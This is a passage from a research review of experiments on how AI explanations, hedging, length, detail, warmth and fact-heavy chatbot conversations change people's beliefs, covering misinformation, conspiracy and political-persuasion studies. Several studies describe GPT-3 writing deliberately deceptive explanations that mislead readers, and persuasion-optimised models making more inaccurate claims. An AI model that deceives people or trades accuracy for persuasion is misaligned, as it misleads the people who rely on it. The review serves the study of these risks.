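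Some of the honest explanations were also poor. One false headline claimed that Michelle Obama thinks she and her husband deserve appointments to the Supreme Court, and GPT-3's honest explanation of why it was false began by calling the claim "a matter of some dispute". A better test would use honest and deceptive explanations of similar quality and compare people who gave the same first rating.

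An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that deceptive and honest AI explanations are equally convincing. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest AI Systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) showed 128 people 14 headlines with explanations from GPT-3 and converted their ratings to accuracy scores. This study is separate from the later one, although MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists both papers under one project.

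| Accuracy | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged across both kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24. These results fit the title, but the researchers tested only whether each effect differed from zero, not whether the two were equal in size. The results for true headlines also conflict with the later experiment. In 2022, honest explanations moved people almost three times as far as deceptive ones, whereas in the later data the deceptive ones moved them further.

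With only 14 headlines, a few unusually good or bad explanations could produce such a pattern. There was no bare-verdict group, so we can't tell from the 2022 results how much of the change came from the reasons. The two experiments support the claim that GPT-3's deceptive explanations persuaded people about as well as its honest ones, but they don't establish that the deceptive ones were more persuasive.

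### When people can check the evidence

An explanation made no clear difference in a more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants assessed eight claims with an AI's help. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI's verdict was "false", with 31% certainty. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and they could open two documents with the evidence behind the verdict.

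One group saw only the verdict and the certainty score. A second also got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. Half of the verdicts were right. The researchers also varied whether the AI's certainty was above or below 50%.

| Share of decisions to use the AI's verdict | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
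|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 54.2% | 57.8% | 51.8% |
| AI right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| AI wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

People followed the AI about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong, and they followed it more when it was more certain. The differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations mattered more for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

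This result conflicts less with the earlier experiments than it seems to, because Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Based on the group averages and the reported test statistic, explaining the verdict could have reduced its use by as much as 3 percentage points or increased it by as much as 10. That range leaves room for a modest benefit like the ones in the other experiments.

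The experiment also measured a different outcome. It recorded how often people relied on the AI, but it couldn't show how far their beliefs moved because they gave no rating before seeing the AI's verdict. Someone who chooses to do more research may still think the AI is probably right.

The documents probably mattered as well. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people rarely clicked on links to sources. Here the evidence was in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. That figure was 83% among people given no explanation, 57% among those given an explanation of the verdict, and 55% among those given one about uncertainty. Some people apparently used the explanation as a substitute for the documents. People with and without explanations still made similar decisions, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the same evidence.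 But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have responded to the explanations alone.

Participants rated explanations of the verdict 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.7 for the control group's plain restatement of the verdict and certainty, though their decisions were much the same with either. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.43, but the researchers also report negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results can't both be right, because average trust was similar in all three groups.

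The effect of an explanation may depend on whether the reader can check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Explanations from a language model increased agreement with the model's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the model was wrong, explanations also increased the share of people who reached the right answer, from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

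This result is nearly the opposite of the one in the headline experiment, where explanations made wrong verdicts more misleading. An LSAT question usually contains all the facts a reader needs, so someone who works through a bad explanation can find the mistake. Someone reading a headline about Elon Musk's plans for Facebook has to know the facts already or look them up. Even on LSAT questions, though, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors.

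Other findings also suggest that the kind of explanation matters. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced overreliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged an AI's answers more accurately when they saw reasons for and against the answer than when they saw the answer alone. One-sided explanations led them to accept more wrong answers than two-sided ones did.

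### How much of the change comes from the verdict?

We can roughly estimate how much of an explained verdict's effect comes from the verdict alone by dividing the effect of a bare verdict by the effect of a verdict with an explanation. For the health statements, the effect is how far people moved toward the AI's position after a plausible explanation or a bare verdict. For headlines and trivia, it is the gap between people's final ratings after right and wrong feedback.

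| | Bare verdict | Verdict with explanation | Verdict's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health statements, people who moved | 57.5% | 68.8% | 84% |
| Health statements, distance moved | 2.7 points | 4.6 points | 58% |
| False headlines, gap | 0.71 points | 1.03 points | 69% |
| True headlines, gap | 1.01 points | 1.41 points | 72% |
| False trivia, gap | 1.19 points | 1.20 points | 99% |
| True trivia, gap | 1.38 points | 1.65 points | 84% |

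When the explanation is plausible and the subject is health or news, the verdict seems to account for roughly 60% to 85% of the effect on belief, and the reasons account for the rest. For headlines, a reasonable single guess for the verdict's share is about 70%. For trivia, and for explanations that are irrelevant or don't support their conclusion, the reasons add little or nothing.

These shares describe the effect of adding reasons to a verdict. None of the experiments gave people reasons alone. Suppose a verdict alone moves people 0.7 points, reasons alone move them 0.8, and both together move them 1.0. Adding reasons to the verdict would then contribute 0.3 points, while adding the verdict to the reasons would contribute only 0.2. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that reads the argument without being told the AI's conclusion, which is difficult because most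 arguments reveal their conclusion.

Even a 30% share of the effect may be more than the reasons justified. GPT-3 argued both sides of every headline, so under Bayes' rule an explanation that people couldn't check should have had almost no effect on their beliefs beyond that of the verdict. But people didn't know that GPT-3 had argued both sides.

The split could also differ with current models. The headline and health experiments used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, whose explanations were often clumsy. Better writing should make the reasons more persuasive, but people may also trust the verdicts of newer systems more, which are right more often. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

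## How do length, detail, confidence and style change the effect?

Hedging makes an AI's answer less persuasive, while extra length and detail usually make it more persuasive. Persuasive wording, a warm tone and references to the reader's background have not reliably helped.

Under Bayes' rule, an explanation's length, detail, confidence or style should change how sure a reader is of the answer only if right and wrong answers tend to differ in that feature.

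### Length

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell which answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the study, 179 Americans each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that each one was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, for multiple-choice exam questions, and from GPT-4o mini for trivia questions.

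The researchers varied length and certainty separately. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest answers had about nine words and gave no reason, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". At each length, the answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none. Steyvers and colleagues found that the data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor for short explanations versus none was over 100.

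The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person rated a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would produce 50%. The figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers without a reason, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are probably low because the model's claims of certainty were unrelated to how certain it was. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59% to 60%.

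The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information to readers.

The researchers got the short explanations by asking the models to use as few words as possible. The long ones therefore contained more reasons and facts as well as more words, and the experiment can't show which of these people responded to. The result fits Petty and Cacioppo's finding that people who aren't weighing arguments closely are swayed by the number of arguments. Most participants knew too little to weigh the explanations closely. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the AI was right in 39% of the same cases.

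### Detail

Wu and colleagues varied detail and confidence in an experiment with 304 Americans, who each rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions before and after reading an AI's response. For factual claims, the AI answered a question, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place. The opinions came from a Reddit debating forum, and the AI argued for or against them. A low-detail response had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response had at least two of each.

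Extra detail increased both of the study's measures of belief change. The odds that someone would switch sides were about 2.4 times as high, and people moved 3.7 points further toward the AI's position on the 100-point scale. These estimates are for hedged responses, but the researchers found no sign that the effect of detail depended on tone. The researchers can't separate the effects of sources, facts and statistics, because all three increased together. The high-detail responses were almost certainly longer too, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations persuade more when they contain more facts, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

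People moved 15.4 points toward the AI's position on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions, and they were also more likely to switch sides on facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that people are more receptive when a claim is verifiable. But the AI was always right about the facts, so some participants may have recognised the correct answer. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. These were the people who disagreed with the AI most, so leaving them out slightly exaggerates its influence. The analysis only compared the two tasks overall, so it doesn't show whether detail or tone mattered more for facts than for opinions.

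An experiment can only show whether detail helps people catch an AI's mistakes if the AI makes some. In the puzzle used in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which piece to place next, but can't see which piece the AI picks. The researchers showed 210 British participants recorded exchanges between a person and GPT-4.1, which had picked the intended piece only 36% of the time, and asked whether they would accept each move. Each participant saw one kind of message.

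| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The original messages were often vague, and some just repeated the instruction. People who read them could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description added only about five words, but it let people compare the piece the AI had chosen with the one they had asked for. They accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often and right moves just as often.

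As with the LSAT questions, the extra text helped because people had something to check it against.

### Confidence and hedging

People trust an AI's answer more when it sounds more certain. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". Every figure listed is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 ratings, but the range is far too wide to be chance. Steyvers and colleagues found the same order with real model answers. People were most confident in answers worded as "sure", less confident in "somewhat sure" and least confident in "not sure". The evidence was strong for all three models, with Bayes factors above 100.

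Sounding very sure may not persuade people more than simply stating the answer. Wu and colleagues compared hedged responses with neutral ones and with assertive ones that used phrases such as "undoubtedly". People moved 10.6 points toward the AI after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an assertive one. The gap between hedged and neutral responses is clear, but the gap between neutral and assertive ones is about two standard errors, so assertive wording may have slightly reduced the effect or made no difference.

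Participants also moved away from the AI's position more often when its response was hedged, in 23% of trials compared with about 17.5% for each of the other tones. Some of them may have taken "I'm not sure, but this is false" as a hint that the claim was true.

#### Do hedges help people make better decisions?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and showed most of them answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could search the web.

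| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that a hedge's exact wording matters. The group that saw first-person hedges and the group that saw impersonal ones didn't clearly differ in agreement or accuracy. Hedging lowered agreement more within the impersonal group, where people agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, compared with 73% and 80% in the first-person group. First-person hedges did clearly make people less willing to use the system, by about a third of a point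 on a 5-point scale.

Hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers placed them at random, on right and wrong answers alike. This is probably because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so relying on it less was likely to help. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people rely less on correct answers.

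In the puzzle experiment, the effect of hedges depended on which moves had them. When Poelitz and colleagues hedged only the wrong moves, acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, and people accepted nearly as many right moves as before. No real system could do this, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. When the researchers instead hedged moves for which GPT-4.1's own estimates showed high uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on right moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance. With these hedges, people were no better overall at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone. They were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences, so these figures may not carry over exactly to real use.

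Steyvers and colleagues simulated an AI whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one.

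Models don't usually express uncertainty in their wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models hedged little and reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. A confident tone from such a model is almost no evidence that it is right. Other ways of showing uncertainty don't always help. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors.

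### Persuasive wording

Asking a model to be persuasive doesn't seem to make its explanations work better. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction and a short profile, such as that of a 17-year-old who studied five to ten hours a week and had never failed a class. One group got no explanation. The other three got explanations of similar length that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of the 20 decisions, participants found out whether they had been right.

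Contrary to their prediction, Marusich and colleagues found that more persuasive explanations didn't make people follow the AI more or get fewer answers right. People followed the AI most after neutral explanations, about 0.45 standard deviations more than people who saw only the prediction, as estimated from the reported test statistic. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical significance, and extremely persuasive ones made no clear difference. The prompt for extremely persuasive explanations produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

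None of the explanations clearly changed accuracy, partly because people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. If explanations raise agreement by 5 percentage points in both cases, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which this study could easily have missed. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would make the benefit even smaller.

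The paper's title mentions narrative explanations, but the experiment doesn't test the effect of narrative. All of the explanations were in connected prose, with no list of factors or other format for comparison. Marusich and colleagues describe earlier work in which Martens and colleagues turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into stories. General users found the stories more convincing about 90% of the time, but were no more likely to agree with the model's decisions. This is another reason to be wary of studies that only measure how convincing people find an explanation.

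### Warmth and personal context

Many chatbots now remember a user's job and hobbies, and can explain things in those terms. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether such tailored explanations make chatbots more persuasive. In the study, 407 British participants learned about an invented city whose experts wanted to set money aside for risks in a flood-barrier project. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave both answers again.

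All four versions of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added praise and emojis. The contextualised versions mentioned the participant's background and used analogies from it, so a nurse might get a comparison with a hospital ward.

| Version | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% |
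| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Contextualised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm and contextualised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding warmth or context alone made it about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was only about 3 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance. The four versions had similar effects on people's decisions, and neither warmth nor context clearly changed how much people trusted the assistant.

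Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background may fit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. That is possible, but the pattern is surprising and the evidence is modest. Each group had only about 100 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from 2 to 21 points. The result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it. Averaged across the other feature, warmth and context each lowered persuasion by about 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

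The manipulations also had unintended effects. Contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and context made the text easier to read. After adjustment for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and context were no longer clear, but their interaction remained. The extra words didn't make the assistant more persuasive, which is some evidence that longer answers persuade mainly when they give more reasons.

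Tailoring the substance of an explanation may work better than tailoring its examples. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Yang, Kagawa and Baba in which explanations that matched people's own criteria for a decision increased agreement with the AI in two of three tasks.

The flood-barrier scenario had no correct answer, so it can't show whether answers with warmth or context are more likely to be right. There is no obvious reason why an answer with a gardening analogy would be right more often than one without. Warm answers could even be slightly less reliable, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate.

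### Which effects have the best evidence?

Hedging comes first because it made answers less persuasive in five experiments with different tasks and models. Detail comes before length because research on conversations also supports its effect, though no experiment here fully separates detail from length. The evidence on assertive wording, persuasive wording, and warmth and context comes mainly from one experiment each. Those experiments could have missed small effects, so they are stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

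| Feature, from strongest evidence to weakest | Effect on belief or agreement | Is it a sign that the answer is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | Lowers it | A warning only if hedges fall mostly on wrong answers |
| More detail | Raises it | Only if the reader can check the detail |
| Greater length | Raises it | No |
| Assertive instead of neutral wording | No clear gain, perhaps a small loss | Hardly, because models sound confident either way |
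| Persuasive instead of neutral wording | No clear gain | Probably not, because a model can write this way for any answer |
| Warmth and personal context | No reliable gain | Probably not |

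## How much of a chatbot's persuasion comes from facts and evidence?

A chatbot's persuasiveness seems to depend heavily on facts and evidence. Chatbots persuade people much less when they argue without them, and usually persuade people more when they supply more of them. Nobody has reliably measured how much of the effect comes from facts and evidence, because experiments that change the number of facts nearly always change something else too.

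### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether evidence could change beliefs that many psychologists considered immune to it. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe the theory and their evidence for it. Most then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory and given it each person's reasons, so it could address the evidence that person found convincing. The comparison group talked with it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

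The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, belief fell by about 20% among people who argued with the AI. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after two months and found no measurable recovery in belief. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

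People who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world also changed their minds, but only by about 6 points.

Two details suggest that the evidence mattered. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About one participant in 80 had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The model did not clearly reduce belief in these real conspiracies, although there were too few for a precise estimate. Costello and colleagues still do not settle how the model persuaded people, because every conversation was different and mixed rational argument with social cues.

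*Just the facts* describes a follow-up experiment in which researchers assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4. In some versions, people knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, or were told to debate it. In another, the AI kept its answers concise, and in another it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. All of these still reduced belief. The only version that had no effect was one in which the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

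The merely informative version is the most revealing, because people changed their minds without any of the usual techniques of persuasion. The concise version shows that the AI didn't need long responses to persuade people. The null result for the version without counterevidence is a little weaker than it looks. If the eight groups were about the same size, each had around 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

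*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a less clear-cut case. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, researchers recruited 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views about it, such as that it was staged. A five-turn conversation with a model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups, which included people who had read a fact sheet about the shooting. An analysis of the language suggested that the AI had encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as rebutting claims.

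That makes sense for an event only days old, when there are few established facts to cite. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the AI were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. Facts about the first shooting could hardly have refuted theories about the second, so at least some participants had apparently learned to wait for evidence.

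### Political arguments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive, which looked at British political attitudes and covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing" (drawing out someone's views before arguing with them).

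Instructing the chatbot to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. The next best strategy added only 1.37 points to the basic instruction's effect. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, though Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for human persuaders, since people may regard an AI as less empathetic.

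The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

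Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. This measures the benefit of giving the model information about a person beforehand. Models without that information could still respond to whatever people wrote during the conversation, so the 8.5 points may already include most of the benefit of answering a person's actual objections. The small gain from personalisation therefore does not necessarily conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where the AI answered each person's own reasons.

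Information may also partly explain why conversations persuade people more than written messages do. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for many more claims than fit in 200 words.

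An earlier and smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), compared generic messages with tailored and interactive ones on controversial American issues. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones, but a smaller study could easily have missed a difference of only about three points.

Facts also seem to matter when people choose a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a chatbot that supported one of the top two candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish elections. According to Vanguard, the chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.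 About one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed which candidate they said they would vote for, compared with one in 25 Americans.

The chatbots persuaded mostly by being polite and offering evidence, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both this study and Hackenburg's, told AFP that the results go against a dominant view in political psychology that people ignore facts that conflict with their identity or party. He also pointed out that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

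### More facts, but less accurate ones

In the British study, changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score every claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% of claims were accurate overall. The share fell when the most persuasive models had instructions to use information:

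| Share of claims rated accurate | Other instructions | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

For GPT-4o, combining these shares with the number of claims gives about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones in a typical conversation with the information instruction. With other instructions, a typical conversation contained at most about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. People who talked to the information-heavy version therefore heard about twice as many accurate claims as the others did, and more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

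Training also made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. For the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the average persuasive effect was 15.9 points, but about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

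The false claims don't seem to have made these models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence from comparing conditions, since those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones and start making false claims.

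But people didn't seem to notice the errors. In the later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The same paper notes that chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A preference for evidence therefore offers limited protection if nobody checks the evidence.

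### Can expert humans keep up?

If chatbots persuade by supplying information, they should have an advantage over people, who can't recall and type facts as quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They then argued by text with members of the public, while other participants argued with an AI instructed to supply information. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

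The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament did, and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the human groups.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

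Slowing the AI down made much more difference. In one condition, the researchers limited it to messages about as long as a debater's and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
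|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

The last column compares each group with the AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' gap is 6.0 points instead of the 4.6 in the pooled analysis. The debaters' claim counts are estimates based on the reported increase after coaching (1.6 claims, or 54%).

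The restrictions mainly made the AI seem less informative. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver, but they don't claim to know why. Every claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as the uninvolved students did in Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiment.

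### Is it really the number of facts?

It is fairly clear that information helps, but much less clear that persuasion depends on the number of claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, the correlation between information density and persuasion is 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. In the accepted version, it is 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The intervals are wide because the researchers compared only eight instructions within each part of the study, so the relationship could be almost absent or almost perfect.

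The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is more precise, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the claims. A model told to use facts might also sound more serious, write longer messages or spend less time on small talk, and any of these could contribute to its persuasiveness.

In most of the study's data, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people 9.4 points. At the estimated 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for only 1.7 points, or 18% of the effect. A conversation with no claims would then still move people almost 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with *Just the facts*, where persuasion without counterevidence had no effect.

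One explanation is that the first few facts matter most. The restricted AI made a third as many claims as the unrestricted one but was still about 70% as persuasive (9.7 points instead of 13.8), and the concise debunking conversations also worked. Someone who hears one good answer to their main reason for believing something may change their mind, and further answers may add little. Political attitudes may also differ from conspiracy beliefs. An appeal to fairness can change someone's view of a policy, but it isn't evidence that the moon landings happened.

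Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across their conditions, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained for public use. These figures describe differences between conditions, not the share of persuasion that facts produced.

Other results in the same study suggest that the quality of the arguments also matters. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points. Even if each claim has a larger effect when there are few of them, much of the gain probably came from something else, such as choosing more relevant facts or wording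 them better.

The experiment with the restricted AI has a similar problem. The limits cut the number of claims by two-thirds, but they also cut the number of words by more than four-fifths and made people wait for replies. The researchers note that long, instant messages may persuade partly by giving people less chance to think of objections. In their data, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which favours the explanation that information persuades people. But claims and words rose together in the condition that mattered most, so a regression can only partly separate their effects.

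The comparison with the debaters is harder to explain by the number of claims. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than 5, yet they were equally persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive, even at human speed. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or been better at the parts of persuasion that don't involve facts.

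#### A replication with newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used Hackenburg's information instruction with seven models and found no overall gain. Their two experiments, with 19,145 participants, covered the American minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state college tuition rate. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the AI's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

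| | Basic, August 2025 | Information, August 2025 | Basic, November 2025 | Information, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5) | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash, then 3) | 16.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT (4.1, then 5) | 17.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

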